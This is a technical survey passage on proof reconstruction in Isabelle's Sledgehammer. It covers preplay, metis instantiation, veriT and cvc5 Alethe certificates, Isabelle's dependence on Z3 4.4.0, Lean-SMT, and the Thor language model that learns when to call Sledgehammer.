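Sledgehammer no longer depends on `metis` alone. After an external prover finds a proof and minimisation removes the unnecessary facts, Sledgehammer tries several Isabelle methods with the remaining facts and suggests the fastest method that works. The developers call this trial preplay, and each method gets one second by default.

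The candidate proof methods include `metis` with different translations of types and λ-expressions, `smt`, general methods such as `simp`, `auto` and `blast`, and the arithmetic methods `linarith` and `presburger`. In the manual's example, [a] = [b] ⟹ a = b, four external provers find a proof, and Sledgehammer suggests `by simp` for each of them, with times between 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds. This suggestion contains nothing from the external proofs, not even the name of a fact.

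Minimisation matters here because Isabelle's methods slow down when they receive many facts. Desharnais and Blanchette, in *Sledgehammering without ATPs*, measured the running times of successful calls. The median for `auto` was 12 milliseconds with four facts and about 1.1 seconds with 64, which exceeds the preplay time limit. The median for `metis` rose from 17 to 404 milliseconds.

Desharnais and Blanchette also ran these methods directly on facts from Sledgehammer's filter, without waiting for an external proof. Together, the methods proved 46.8% of 5,000 goals, including some on which the external provers had failed. For example, the ATPs timed out on the goal that adding lists of numbers element by element is associative, but `simp` proved it with seven library facts.

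Because preplay has a time limit, its outcome can depend on the computer. A call that takes 0.8 seconds on a fast workstation passes, but would take 1.6 seconds and fail on a laptop half as fast. Bartl and colleagues used a fresh Isabelle installation for their experiment and reset the part of the fact filter that learns from earlier proofs. They still warn that the results are "not entirely reproducible", because of the time limits and because some provers can behave differently between runs.

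The one-second limit does not apply to a line already in a theory file. A slower computer may just take longer to check it, but a build with its own time limit can still fail.

### Generated Isar proofs

If no single method works, Sledgehammer can try to turn the ATP's proof into an Isar proof with several steps, much as Paulson and Susanto did in their line-by-line reconstruction. Each step is a smaller goal, so it is easier for `metis` or another method to prove. By default, Sledgehammer does this only when it has no working one-line proof. Users can also request an Isar proof, in which case each Isar step covers up to ten steps of the ATP's proof.

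In 2010, Böhme and Nipkow called this kind of replay "clearly the way to go" and wanted to revive it to save the proofs that `metis` lost. They also described the existing version as brittle, and it turned out to be hard to make reliable. In a later exchange with Paulson on the Isabelle developers' mailing list, Blanchette called the generated texts "semi-intelligible Isar monsters". Paulson complained that they often did not work and introduced functions that seemed unnecessary, but he found that when they did work, they often suggested relevant lemmas.

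These functions are Skolem functions. An Isar proof has to use the command `obtain` to show that a suitable function exists before later steps can refer to it. Blanchette agreed that something was broken in this part of the translation. It had worked much better in 2016, and he suspected that the provers had since changed their output formats. He did not expect a fix in the next release, since he and the two other maintainers worked on the code as a "hobby".

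### Proofs found by newer provers

In *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (2022), Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues ran a much larger study in the style of Judgement Day. They randomly selected 50 AFP entries and took 100 goals from each, at regular intervals so that neighbouring goals would not be too similar. Each of the 17 provers had 30 seconds of processor time per problem, and most problems contained 512 library facts.

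The best single configuration, which used cvc5, proved 2,859 of the 5,000 goals (57.2%). All configurations of all provers together proved 3,508 (70.1%). Running that many configurations on one goal is impractical, but a selection of 16, each run for 30 seconds, still proved 3,440.

These figures count proofs that the external provers found, which Desharnais and colleagues did not try to reconstruct in Isabelle. To guard against incorrect proofs, they used only sound translations and provers that had been trustworthy in the past. The 70.1% therefore corresponds to the 54% in Judgement Day, not the 48%. Even that comparison is rough because the goals and time limits differ. An earlier evaluation with better fact filters reached 76.7% on the Judgement Day goals, and Desharnais and colleagues suggest that those goals may be relatively easy.

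Some of the new proofs might also be hard to reconstruct. In the basic set-up, the provers together solved 3,321 goals, 146 of them only when the problem was in a higher-order format. Desharnais and colleagues describe reconstructing higher-order proofs in Isabelle as a partly open question.

Desharnais and Blanchette later reported a success rate of 72.1% for Sledgehammer's default set of external provers on a different selection of 5,000 goals. They do not say whether a goal counted as solved only if Isabelle could rebuild the proof, so this figure may not reflect how many theorems a user would have obtained.

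### Giving metis more specific facts

Bartl and colleagues used the same 50 AFP entries as the 2022 study but included reconstruction. They wanted to fix `metis` timeouts by replacing general facts with the specific instances the proof needs.

Suppose that `metis` has to prove 1 < Suc (Suc x) and that one of the available facts is m < n ⟶ Suc m < Suc n. In its proof, Metis first replaces m by 0 and n by a new variable y, and later replaces y by Suc x. The new tool follows the proof backwards from the contradiction and combines these substitutions. The result is m := 0 and n := Suc x, which gives the instance

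0 < Suc x ⟶ Suc 0 < Suc (Suc x).

If Isabelle runs `metis` again with this instance, Metis no longer has to search for the values of m and n. Bartl and colleagues prove that a Metis proof from the instantiated clauses always exists and needs no more steps than the original. The translation between Isabelle and Metis can occasionally change the clauses, though, so Sledgehammer preplays the new call too.

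The instances come from Metis's own proof, not the external prover's, so `metis` must succeed once before the tool can help. Sledgehammer gives it five seconds for this attempt instead of one. It does not allow five seconds for every suggested call, although that would be simpler, because Isabelle would then have to rerun the slow calls each time it processed the theory.

Taking the instances directly from an ATP's proof could also help when `metis` does not find a proof within five seconds. However, E, SPASS, Vampire and Zipperposition do not record which variables in their clauses correspond to those in the original facts. Some SMT solvers, including cvc5, can print the instances they used, and Bartl and colleagues mention this as a possible extension.

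One example comes from a development on Euclidean geometry. The goal is to prove that two line segments have the same length if their halves do. cvc5 found a proof from four facts, but `metis` did not finish within a second. With the right instances of those facts, `metis` took 50 milliseconds.

Instantiating facts can also change which proof method is fastest in preplay. For natural numbers x and i with i > 0, the solver veriT proved x ≤ xⁱ using five library facts. `metis` reconstructed the proof in 82 milliseconds, while `auto` failed with the same facts. Once the facts were instantiated, `auto` needed only two of them and finished in 7 milliseconds. The shorter proof is also easier to understand because it omits the trivial facts.

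For their evaluation, Bartl and colleagues chose 100 goals at random from each entry and ran E, Vampire and Zipperposition. They left out SMT solvers because of Metis's lack of arithmetic, and they turned off every reconstruction method except `metis`. The provers found proofs for 3,373 of the 5,000 goals, with the following results:

| Outcome in Isabelle | Proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-line `metis` call with general facts | 3,128 | 92.7% |
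| One-line `metis` call with instantiated facts | 44 | 1.3% |
| Isar proof with several steps | 37 | 1.1% |
| No reconstruction | 164 | 4.9% |

The 44 additional proofs are a small share of the total but 18% of the cases in which the ordinary one-line call had failed. Calls with `ext` contributed about as many, 53 of the one-line proofs. The external provers found proofs for 67.5% of all 5,000 goals, and Sledgehammer produced an Isabelle proof for 64.2%. The difference would probably be smaller with the other methods turned on, as they normally are.

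In another run, Sledgehammer instantiated facts whenever it could, even if the ordinary call worked. The average `metis` call then took 137 milliseconds instead of 221. Isabelle saves this time whenever it rechecks the proofs, and the AFP contains more than 90,000 `metis` calls. But Bartl and colleagues decided that the longer proof lines would bother most users, so by default Sledgehammer uses instances only if the normal preplay fails.

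### What a suggested line means

When every method fails in preplay, Sledgehammer may still print a `metis` call to show which facts the external prover used. A notice normally warns the user that reconstruction failed. In 2022 a code change accidentally removed this notice, so the failed calls looked like ordinary suggestions.

One user copied such a call into a theory and asked why it ran without finishing. An experienced Isabelle user considered a bug in the translation or the external prover, but thought Sledgehammer would not suggest the call if the external proof were wrong. People familiar with the code explained that probably no method had worked and that Sledgehammer had printed `metis` as the default. The developers had discovered after a few months that the notice was missing and had already restored it for Isabelle2023.

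The missing notice could not lead to a false theorem, because Isabelle still had to run the call. But a person or program would have been wrong to take the printed line as proof, because until Isabelle runs it, the line shows only that an external prover reported success and used the listed facts. The same is true of suggestions made with the preplay time limit set to 0, since Sledgehammer then skips the trial run and shows no times next to them.

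In Sledgehammer's options for regression tests, the outcome `some` means that Sledgehammer found a proof, while `some_preplayed` also requires a successful preplay. A test that accepts `some` can therefore pass even if no Isabelle method has proved the goal.

A line that has passed preplay gives much better evidence, because an Isabelle method has proved the goal in the current session. The proof may still depend on a false lemma introduced with `sorry`. Sledgehammer's `falsify` option, which is off by default, searches for contradictions between the goal and the background facts, and sometimes finds that the background facts contradict each other.

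## Finer proof certificates from veriT and cvc5, 2019 to 2026

Isabelle's first replay code could read only Z3's certificates, but other solvers sometimes found the proof. CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, was one of the best solvers on Sledgehammer's problems, yet it printed no proofs for problems with quantifiers. If the built-in methods failed on the facts from a CVC4 proof, Sledgehammer's last resort was an `smt` call, in which Z3 had to prove the goal again. Schurr, Fleury and Desharnais explain in *Reliable Reconstruction of Fine-Grained Proofs in a Proof Assistant* that Z3 often could not, because CVC4 had more elaborate techniques for choosing instances of quantified facts. The user then had to write the proof by hand.

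Z3's certificates also contained coarse steps such as `th-lemma`, and Böhme's team could not change the solver. The solver veriT helped with both problems. It is open source, supports the same instantiation techniques as CVC4, and produces proofs that record in small steps how it handles quantifiers. Mathias Fleury and Hans-Jörg Schurr wrote replay code for it, and later changed veriT itself to print the information Isabelle needed.

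### An Alethe proof

veriT's proof format has since become a format in its own right, called Alethe, with a specification that lists 103 rules. An Alethe certificate uses the syntax of SMT-LIB and always ends in a contradiction. Consider this lemma:

```
lemma "a = b ⟹ b = c ⟹ a = c"
  by (smt (verit))
```

Isabelle sends veriT the formulas a = b, b = c and the negated goal, ¬ a = c. The certificate could look like this:

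```
(assume h1 (= a b))
(assume h2 (= b c))
(assume h3 (not (= a c)))
(step t1 (cl (not (= a b)) (not (= b c)) (= a c))
   :rule eq_transitive)
(step t2 (cl)
   :rule resolution :premises (t1 h1 h2 h3))
```

An `assume` line repeats an assertion. A `step` line derives a clause, marked by `cl`, and names the rule and any earlier lines it uses. (SMT-LIB's own `or` needs at least two arguments, so it cannot express an empty clause.)

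Isabelle converts the text into typed terms, reading a clause as a disjunction and the empty clause as `False`. It checks that h1, h2 and h3 match the formulas it sent, and the kernel assumes them, which gives {a = b} ⊢ a = b and two similar theorems. Step t1 has no premises because it holds for any a, b and c. Isabelle proves it from the transitivity of equality:

⊢ ¬ a = b ∨ ¬ b = c ∨ a = c.

Step t2 combines this clause with the three assumptions. Resolving it with h1 leaves ¬ b = c ∨ a = c, and resolving that with h2 leaves a = c, which contradicts h3. The replay ends with

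{a = b, b = c, ¬ a = c} ⊢ False,

and Isabelle obtains the lemma by contradiction, as it does after replaying a Z3 proof. Resolution in Alethe is purely propositional, so Isabelle does not have to find values for variables at t2.

Z3's certificate for this lemma would be about as detailed. The two formats differ more in how they treat quantifiers, simplification and arithmetic. For example, when veriT renames the variable in ∃x. f x to v, it uses the command `anchor` to open a subproof in which x stands for v. It derives x = v, then f x = f v, and closes the subproof with the equation (∃x. f x) = (∃v. f v).

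### First results with veriT

Fleury and Schurr ran the `smt` calls in the Isabelle distribution with veriT in place of Z3. Of 502 calls, veriT proved 451, and Isabelle replayed 447 of those proofs. In the other 51 cases, veriT ran out of time or gave up. The comparison favoured Z3, since theory developers had kept these calls because Z3 solved them and the replay was fast. But Fleury and Schurr left out calls that needed bit-vectors or Z3's extensions, which veriT does not support.

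The tests exposed a bug in veriT, which sometimes replaced a term with an equivalent one without printing a step for it. They also exposed a weakness in Isabelle's arithmetic method `linarith`. If x and y are integers and 16 ≤ 10x − 25y, then 20 ≤ 10x − 25y, because the right-hand side is a multiple of 5. `linarith` did not round this way, so it failed to find a contradiction in one proof. Fleury and Schurr added a procedure that divides each inequality by the greatest common divisor of its coefficients.

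A more general problem was that veriT could silently change clauses between any two steps by removing double negations or repeated literals, or by swapping the sides of an equation. If step t1 above had contained b = a instead of a = b, it would not have matched h1 exactly, and Isabelle would have had to reorder the equation first. The replay code had to allow for such changes everywhere, often by calling the simplifier.

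Fleury and Schurr also added the new method to Sledgehammer's preplay. On a formalisation of a resolution prover, Sledgehammer suggested `smt` with Z3 for 90 goals and with veriT for 25. On a formalisation of SSA, a program representation used in compilers, it suggested Z3 for 109 and veriT for 4. Their results also include a row labelled "Oracle", which counts cases where an external solver, often CVC4, found a proof that Isabelle could not rebuild, not oracle theorems in Isabelle's sense. There were 9 such cases for the resolution prover and 63 for SSA.

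### Changing the solver to suit the checker

For Isabelle2021, Schurr and colleagues changed both veriT and Isabelle. veriT began printing a step when it shortened P ∨ P to P or removed a double negation, and it gained 17 rules for simplifications that it had previously recorded under one general rule. Isabelle had replayed that general rule by trying several proof methods in turn, ending with `metis`. Now, if veriT simplifies a × 0 × f(x) to 0, it labels the step `prod_simplify`, so Isabelle can call the simplifier with only arithmetic lemmas and replace f(x), whose content does not matter, with a placeholder.

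The most useful addition was for arithmetic. No integer x satisfies both 2x ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 2x, although x = 3/2 does. In Alethe, this can be a single step:

```
(step t1 (cl (not (<= (* 2 x) 3)) (not (<= 3 (* 2 x))))
   :rule la_generic :args ((div 1 2) (div 1 2)))
```

The arguments are coefficients. Isabelle multiplies both inequalities by 1/2 and, because x is an integer, rounds the results to x ≤ 1 and 2 ≤ x. Adding these gives 2 ≤ 1. For a strict inequality A < B between integers with the coefficient p/q, the replay code derives

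p · (A div q) + p · (if B mod q = 0 then 1 else 0) ≤ p · (B div q).

With 2x < 3 and the coefficient 1/2, this gives x ≤ 1. With 2x < 4 it gives x + 1 ≤ 2, since 4 is divisible by 2 and the inequality is strict.

By Farkas' lemma, suitable coefficients exist for every contradictory set of linear inequalities over the real numbers. veriT's simplex algorithm already computed them during its search, so veriT only had to print them. Before this change, Isabelle had to search for them with `linarith`, which finds only integer coefficients and fails when a step needs rounding.

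The extra detail made proofs longer. To eliminate the quantifier in ∃x. P x, Z3 uses one step and veriT uses eight, several of which rename x. Isabelle represents bound variables by position and ignores their names, so the replay code skips the renaming steps or replaces them with reflexivity. Four steps remain in this example. Schurr and colleagues note that, with skipping, the `smt` method no longer confirms every step of the certificate. The theorem is as safe as before because the kernel still derives it.

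### What veriT added to Sledgehammer

Schurr and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on almost 19,000 goals from an extended Isabelle library and three other developments. They allowed 30 seconds for the external prover and one second for each method in preplay. The table shows the share of goals for which the external prover found a proof but preplay failed.

| External prover | Preplay with Z3 only | Preplay with Z3 and veriT |
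|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| E | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| veriT | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Z3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Schurr and colleagues report that the new method halves the failure rate, which is about right for the average of the four provers. The gain was much larger for CVC4 than for E. CVC4 was most affected by Z3's weaker handling of quantifiers before the change.

The failures were already rare, so the overall success rate rose only slightly. On the Isabelle library, CVC4 found proofs for 56% of the goals. Isabelle could rebuild proofs for 54.5% of the goals without veriT and 55.5% with it. Accepting CVC4's answers on trust would therefore have added at most half a percentage point to the rate with veriT.

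With CVC4 as the external prover, the total time to run the suggested proofs fell by 13%, from 363.5 to 317 seconds. The saving was 15% on the library but only 4% on a formalisation of the simplex algorithm. Most of the suggested proofs did not use an SMT solver. On the library, 7,047 of the 7,545 proofs used other Isabelle methods.

A finer certificate is not always faster to replay. For the easiest quarter of proofs, replay took at most a tenth of Z3's search time, but up to nine tenths of veriT's. The slowest 1% of replays took at least 27 times as long as the search with Z3, and about 19 times as long with veriT. An earlier study by Böhme had found `rewrite` and `th-lemma` to be the slowest Z3 rules to replay, but a rule for moving negations inwards now took 39% of Z3's replay time.

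### Translating cvc5's proofs

cvc5 can print certificates, but in its own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC). Isabelle's developers could have written a parser and replay code for this format, which requires someone who knows both systems well. Lachnitt and colleagues instead extended cvc5 so that it translates its proofs into Alethe before printing them. They hoped to reuse Isabelle's replay code unchanged.

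Many CPC rules, such as modus ponens, have no direct counterpart in Alethe. CPC concludes G from F and F ⟶ G in one step. In Alethe, the translation can convert the implication to the clause ¬F ∨ G and then resolve it with F. Many steps expand in this way because Alethe works with clauses and CPC mostly works with whole formulas. On problems with up to 1,024 library facts, the average certificate grew from 110 lines in CPC to 270 in Alethe.

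Some rules were harder to translate from CPC to Alethe. Both formats have a rule that flattens nested conjunctions and removes duplicates, but CPC's works only on the outermost conjunction, while Alethe's also changes those deeper inside a term. To translate a CPC step that concludes s = t, cvc5 applies Alethe's rule to both sides, which gives s = u and t = u for a fully flattened term u, and then derives s = t from these two equations.

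For a few arithmetic rules, a translation would have been far too long. One CPC rule multiplies both sides of an equation or inequality by a positive factor. Another proves that two expressions are equal if they reduce to the same sum, as 2(x + 1) and x + x + 2 do. Lachnitt and colleagues added corresponding rules to Alethe as a last resort, since every program that reads the format then has to support them. They also changed Alethe so that a numeral such as 123 is always an integer, where previously it could be an integer or a real number depending on the problem's logic. Real numbers now need a decimal point or a fraction.

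The Isabelle side took more work than expected. The replay code had been written for what veriT happened to print, and even its active developers did not know which parts of Alethe it covered. It did not support exclusive or, because no problem from Isabelle contained it. It also lacked a rule for simplifying division that does occur in veriT's proofs. In other places it accepted certificates that violated the specification. Bugs were hard to find because a failure could appear far from its cause. In one case, a replay function seemed to be at fault, but after a long search the team traced the problem to an underscore that earlier code had not deleted from a term.

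### Holes

Alethe is a fine-grained format, but two of its rules count as holes, steps for which the checker must search for its own justification. A solver can use one of them, `hole`, for any step that fits no other rule. cvc5 needs it when a proof introduces a new term without a proper justification, which Alethe does not allow. Lachnitt and colleagues describe such cases as exceedingly rare.

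The other rule, `lia_generic`, introduces any valid disjunction of linear inequalities over the integers and, unlike `la_generic`, gives no coefficients. Finding the justification can take more than polynomial time. Carcara, a separate Alethe checker written in Rust, can replace most such steps in veriT's proofs with detailed proofs obtained from cvc5. Carcara is unverified, so anyone who relies on it alone to check a certificate has to trust it.

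A hole slows an ordinary Isabelle replay but does not weaken the theorem. If Isabelle finds no justification for the hole, the proof fails. Lachnitt and colleagues report that many of the remaining failures are timeouts on holes or on rules that are slow to check, such as `la_generic`.

### Rewrite rules as lemmas

cvc5 has hundreds of rules for simplifying terms, and its developers often add or change them. Writing replay code for each would mean updating Isabelle with every new version of the solver. The developers of cvc5 write many of these rules in a small language called RARE, from which the tool IsaRare generates Isabelle lemmas. Lachnitt and colleagues let users register such lemmas with the replay code. When cvc5 uses a rewrite rule, it also prints the values of the rule's variables, and Isabelle looks up the lemma and fills them in. Nobody has to write any replay code, although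 someone still has to prove each lemma once.

To test this, the team added a command, `slice`, to Carcara. It cuts a single step out of a certificate and turns it into a small problem with its own proof. The team took up to 50 uses of each rewrite rule from every set of problems and replayed each use twice, once with the registered lemma and once with a general method that tried the simplifier and then `auto`.

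The figures published by Lachnitt and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the lemmas are faster and more robust. In six of the seven sets, the general method replayed more steps and took less time. Over all the sets, it succeeded on 9,389 of 9,468 steps, and the lemmas on 9,309. The columns may have been swapped in print, but if they are correct, the reason to prefer the lemmas is easier maintenance rather than speed.

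Isabelle can also leave steps unchecked when it tests a sliced proof. `slice` can replace the part of the proof that leads to the chosen step with a `hole` marked "trust", which Isabelle skips during the test. A passed test is therefore evidence only about the chosen step, not the original problem.

### Checking certificates from outside Isabelle

The `smt` method starts from an Isabelle goal, but Lachnitt and colleagues also wrote `check_smt`, which takes two files, a problem in SMT-LIB and an Alethe certificate for it. It declares the problem's types and constants in Isabelle, imports the problem's assertions as assumptions and replays the certificate. Developers of SMT solvers can thus use Isabelle to check proofs of problems that did not come from Isabelle. Böhme and Weber had done something similar with Z3, but their code for reading SMT-LIB problems never became part of the Isabelle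 distribution and is now lost, according to Fleury and Schurr.

Matching the certificate to the problem is harder for `check_smt` than for the `smt` method, which gives every assertion a name that the solver repeats. Files from other sources may not name their assertions. In that case, `check_smt` compares the formulas themselves and, if they differ, calls `auto` to prove that an assumption in the certificate follows from the assertions.

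The two uses also require different amounts of trust. If the `smt` method misreads an SMT-LIB formula, the result does not fit the original goal and the proof fails. `check_smt` has no original goal to compare with, so the kernel guarantees only that the formulas Isabelle read are contradictory. To conclude that the problem in the file has no solution, a user also has to trust Isabelle's SMT-LIB parser.

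Lachnitt and colleagues used `check_smt` on the 5,000 goals from the seventeen-provers study. Each solver had five minutes to produce a certificate, and Isabelle had 20 minutes to replay it.

| Library facts per problem | cvc5 certificates | Replayed | veriT certificates | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16 | 1,327 | 1,326 | 1,305 | 1,295 |
| up to 128 | 2,524 | 2,508 | 2,331 | 2,307 |
| up to 512 | 2,892 | 2,869 | 2,646 | 2,608 |
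| up to 1,024 | 2,924 | 2,906 | 2,607 | 2,560 |

With up to 1,024 facts, Isabelle replayed 99.4% of cvc5's certificates and 98.2% of veriT's. Translating proofs into Alethe barely reduced the number of these problems cvc5 solved, which was 2,926 when it printed CPC instead. On problems that both solvers proved, replay took an average of 1.3 seconds for cvc5's certificates and 0.3 seconds for veriT's.

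On these problems, oracle mode, which trusts the solver without replaying its proof, would have gained Isabelle at most 18 goals from cvc5 and 47 from veriT, the gap between certificates and successful replays in the same runs. The gain could be larger in everyday use, because few users would wait 20 minutes for a replay and a solver may prove more when it does not have to print a proof. The figures don't cover bit-vectors or floating-point numbers, because Alethe supports only linear arithmetic, quantifiers and uninterpreted functions.

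In a second experiment, closer to normal use, Lachnitt and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on Isabelle's library, where it fell back on the `smt` method for 267 goals. With ten seconds for the whole call, including the solver's search, veriT succeeded on 257, cvc5 on 243 and Z3 on 119. cvc5 proved four of the eight goals that both veriT and Z3 missed.

veriT's shorter certificates were an advantage in this test. veriT also benefited because Schurr and colleagues had selected its search options partly using problems from the same library. Lachnitt and colleagues expect cvc5 to catch up with veriT, and probably overtake it, with more time or further tuning. The low figure for Z3 is more striking because a plain `smt` call still uses it.

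### Isabelle's dependence on Z3 4.4.0

Isabelle still comes with Z3 4.4.0 because its replay code is written for that version's proofs, but such an old solver is increasingly hard to run. In February 2024, *Proven support for Linux ARM64* (Makarius, 2024) listed Z3 among the tools missing on ARM Linux. A slightly newer package from an old Debian release was unstable there, and Makarius's attempts to build the right version had failed.

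cvc5 did not have this problem. Makarius (2025), in *move from CVC4 to cvc5*, announced version 1.2.0 as Sledgehammer's new bundled solver and gave its support for ARM Linux as an extra reason for the change. At that point cvc5 could find proofs and name the facts it had used, but Isabelle could not yet replay its certificates.

The matter became more urgent in October 2025, when Isabelle's developers discussed Apple's plan to stop running programs built for Intel processors. Makarius called the Z3 situation "very bad" and asked whether they could update Z3 or drop it. Paulson expected the work on cvc5 to solve the problem in the next release. Fleury had already added a first version of the code to Isabelle's sources in *early inclusion of cvc5 proof reconstruction*. But `smt (cvc5)` still failed in Blanchette's test that month. The failure also delayed a plan to replace the Z3 calls in the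 AFP.

In the exchange with Paulson, Hanna Lachnitt replied that the code would not be ready for the first release candidate, due two weeks later. cvc5's proofs were far more detailed than veriT's and Isabelle's parser was slow, so the team wanted to make the proofs smaller before people began to use them. The published results therefore came from a version that ordinary users did not have.

veriT is not a complete substitute for Z3 either. Its newer release, 2024.12.1, contains incompatible changes to the proof output. Makarius (2025), in *zombie proof processes*, left Isabelle on the older version and said that the people responsible for SMT would have to decide when to update. Dropping Z3 would also cost Isabelle the replay of bit-vector proofs, at least until someone extends Alethe with bit-vector rules. Lachnitt and colleagues consider this a promising next step because projects such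 as seL4 rely heavily on machine words.

Replay can fail even if the solver stays the same. In July 2025, a change to the order in which Isabelle merges rules from different theories caused a replay to fail in an AFP entry on matrix algorithms. The replay code calls methods such as `auto` for its harder steps, and these methods depend on that order. Makarius restored the old order exactly (*SMT reconstruction failures*, 2025).

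In July 2026, Makarius wrote that Z3 was the main Isabelle tool that still needed Apple's emulator for Intel programs, and warned that the next year's macOS would no longer support such programs. His message is in the thread *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations*, in the same monthly mailing-list archive as Stevens (2026). On 5 October, he solved the macOS part of the problem in the third release candidate of Isabelle2026, which he says includes Z3 4.4.0 for Apple's own processors but still not for ARM Linux.

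The status of cvc5 is less clear. The final release is planned for 24 October, and the release candidate notes mention various improvements to the SMT code. They mention `smt (cvc5)` only in a minor fix to the editor's completion of the keyword `cvc5_rare`, so the method is present, probably with some support for RARE lemmas. The notes don't describe cvc5 replay as ready for general use or give success rates. Authors who need a proof to run on several platforms have better evidence for veriT.

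### Replay in Lean, and proofs from hints

The same choice between replaying a solver's proof and finding a new one arises in Lean, another proof assistant with a small kernel. Its Lean-SMT tactic sends a goal to cvc5 and turns the solver's proof into a Lean proof that the kernel checks. Unlike Isabelle, the tactic uses cvc5's native proof format, which avoids the translation into Alethe but ties it more closely to one solver. As with Isabelle's `smt`, anyone who checks the file later needs the solver.

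A `metis` call avoids that dependence because it keeps only the names of the facts. However, Clune (2026) points out that the proof assistant's own automation must then find a proof independently and may fail. Clune's hint-based reconstruction, also for Lean, is a compromise that gives Lean's automation some of the SMT solver's intermediate facts as hints.

In the earlier example with 2x ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 2x, the hints might be x ≤ 1 and 2 ≤ x. Lean must prove each hint itself, so a wrong hint cannot lead to a false theorem. These two smaller proofs are easier to find than a proof of the whole contradiction, and once Lean has found them, the file no longer needs the solver. The method can fail if Lean's automation cannot prove one of the hints or derive the goal from them.

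## Thor: a language model that decides when to call Sledgehammer, 2021 to 2022

Sledgehammer's developers designed it for a person who clicks a button, reads the suggestion and inserts it into a theory. In 2022 a group that included Albert Jiang and Wenda Li at Cambridge gave this role to a language model. Their system, Thor, writes an Isabelle proof one step at a time and can choose to call Sledgehammer as its next step.

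### PISA and LISA

A program that writes Isabelle proofs has to send each step to Isabelle and read the output. Jiang and his colleagues had already built an interface for this, described on their project page, *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*. It lets a Python script communicate with a running Isabelle session and relies heavily on scala-isabelle, a library by Dominique Unruh.

*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), which presents a later prover for Isabelle, describes what Isabelle returns to such a program after each step. If the step fails, Isabelle returns an error message. If the step applies, Isabelle returns the new proof state, which lists what remains to be proved, and a number for the current depth in a structured proof. Commands such as `have` increase this number, and `by` or `qed` decreases it.

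PISA can also extract training data from existing theories. Each example pairs a proof state with the step the human author took next. The resulting dataset, also called PISA, has 2.49 million examples from Isabelle's higher-order logic library and the October 2021 version of the AFP. States average 369 characters and steps average 33.

The group's first model trained on such data was LISA (2021), which had 163 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. It followed the design of GPT-f, a system by Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever in which a language model reads the proof state as text and generates the next step. LISA proved 33.2% of the theorems in the PISA test set.

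### Why the model needed help with facts

A step such as `by simp` is easy to write, but a `metis` call also has to name the right library facts. The AFP alone contains more than 200,000 theorems, too many for a model of this size to memorise. Listing candidate facts in the input does not work well either, because the model could read only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Thor* that 300 facts with their definitions, a typical selection for an external prover, can take up well over 10,000 characters.

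The model also has to reproduce each name exactly. If a `metis` line is 20 tokens long and the model gets each token right with 80% probability, it writes the whole line correctly only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

Jiang and colleagues measured how often the steps their model generated advanced a proof. The rate was 1.9% for steps that named facts and 28.2% for steps that did not. The choice of facts probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many steps without facts only set up an induction or simplify the goal, which is easier than finishing a proof.

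Jiang, Li and colleagues write on a poster for the same project, also titled *Thor*, that 98.1% of the model's attempts to select facts produced syntax errors. That is everything except the 1.9% that succeeded, so they seem to have counted every failure as a syntax error. But a `metis` call that names real but unhelpful facts has correct syntax, and fails or times out for a different reason.

### Replacing proof steps with a hammer token

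Thor's language model learns when to call Sledgehammer and leaves the choice of facts to it. The model learns this from training data that the group modified in advance. The general procedure runs Sledgehammer on the proof state in every example. If Sledgehammer succeeds, the procedure replaces the original proof step with a special "hammer" token. Otherwise, it leaves the example unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that √2 is irrational. One step derives that a is even from 2b² = a². In the original data, this step is `by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)`. Thor's data keeps the same proof state but replaces the step with the hammer token, so the model never has to produce the names `even_power` and `oddE`.

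Running Sledgehammer on all 2.49 million states, at 30 seconds each, could take more than 20,000 hours of running time. Jiang and colleagues describe a shortcut for Isabelle. They treat every step that contains `metis`, `meson` or `smt` as one that Sledgehammer generated, so a text search can find the steps to replace. (`meson` is another of Isabelle's built-in first-order provers.) Sledgehammer also suggests methods such as `auto`, `simp`, `fastforce` and `blast`, but people often write these themselves, so a text search cannot identify which ones came from Sledgehammer.

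The shortcut is only approximate. People can write `metis` calls by hand, although Blanchette and colleagues had found that nearly all such calls in the early AFP came from Sledgehammer. More often, the shortcut probably misses steps that Sledgehammer could have supplied using other methods. In the proof about √2, Sledgehammer supplied all nine justifications, but a text search would replace only the one that uses `metis` and the four that use `smt`. It would leave the other four, which use `fastforce`, `blast` or `auto`.

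The two ways of labelling also treat failed reconstruction differently. If someone runs Sledgehammer to make the labels, a goal gets the hammer token only if Sledgehammer succeeds on that computer within that time limit. If an ATP finds a proof that Isabelle cannot rebuild, the example keeps the author's original step. With the text search, the label depends on what worked for the author, perhaps years earlier and with different provers. Because published theories have to build, Isabelle could run the `metis` and `smt` lines in them. When reconstruction failed, the author had to prove the goal some other way, and the dataset contains only that proof.

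The AFP's rules also affected the labels. The AFP banned `smt` until October 2017, so authors had to find other proofs for goals that Sledgehammer could solve only with an `smt` call. Some of those goals appear in the data as ordinary steps without a hammer token.

### How Thor searches for a proof

Thor's model has 700 million parameters, again not counting those for the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues first trained it on text from GitHub and research papers, then on the modified PISA data. Its input includes the current proof state and the previous proof step.

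To prove a theorem, Thor samples possible next steps from the model. PISA sends an ordinary step to Isabelle with a time limit of 10 seconds. If the model generates the hammer token, Thor calls Sledgehammer on the current state instead. Each successful step produces a new proof state, and Thor keeps up to 32 states in a queue.

Thor always continues from the state whose steps the model considered most likely. It measures this by adding up the logarithms of their probabilities:

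score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th step. For example, a state reached by two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores log 0.1, so it comes before a state reached by one step with a probability of 0.05. This method is called best-first search. It has no direct measure of how close a state is to a finished proof.

The search ends when Thor finds a proof, when the queue is empty, after 300 queries to the model or after 500 seconds. Sledgehammer ran with its default limit of 30 seconds and five external provers (E, SPASS, Vampire, Z3 and CVC4) on the same machine. Sixteen failed calls that each used the full 30 seconds would leave 20 seconds for everything else, while a search that makes all 300 queries has less than two seconds per query on average. It therefore helps if the model learns not to call Sledgehammer on every state.

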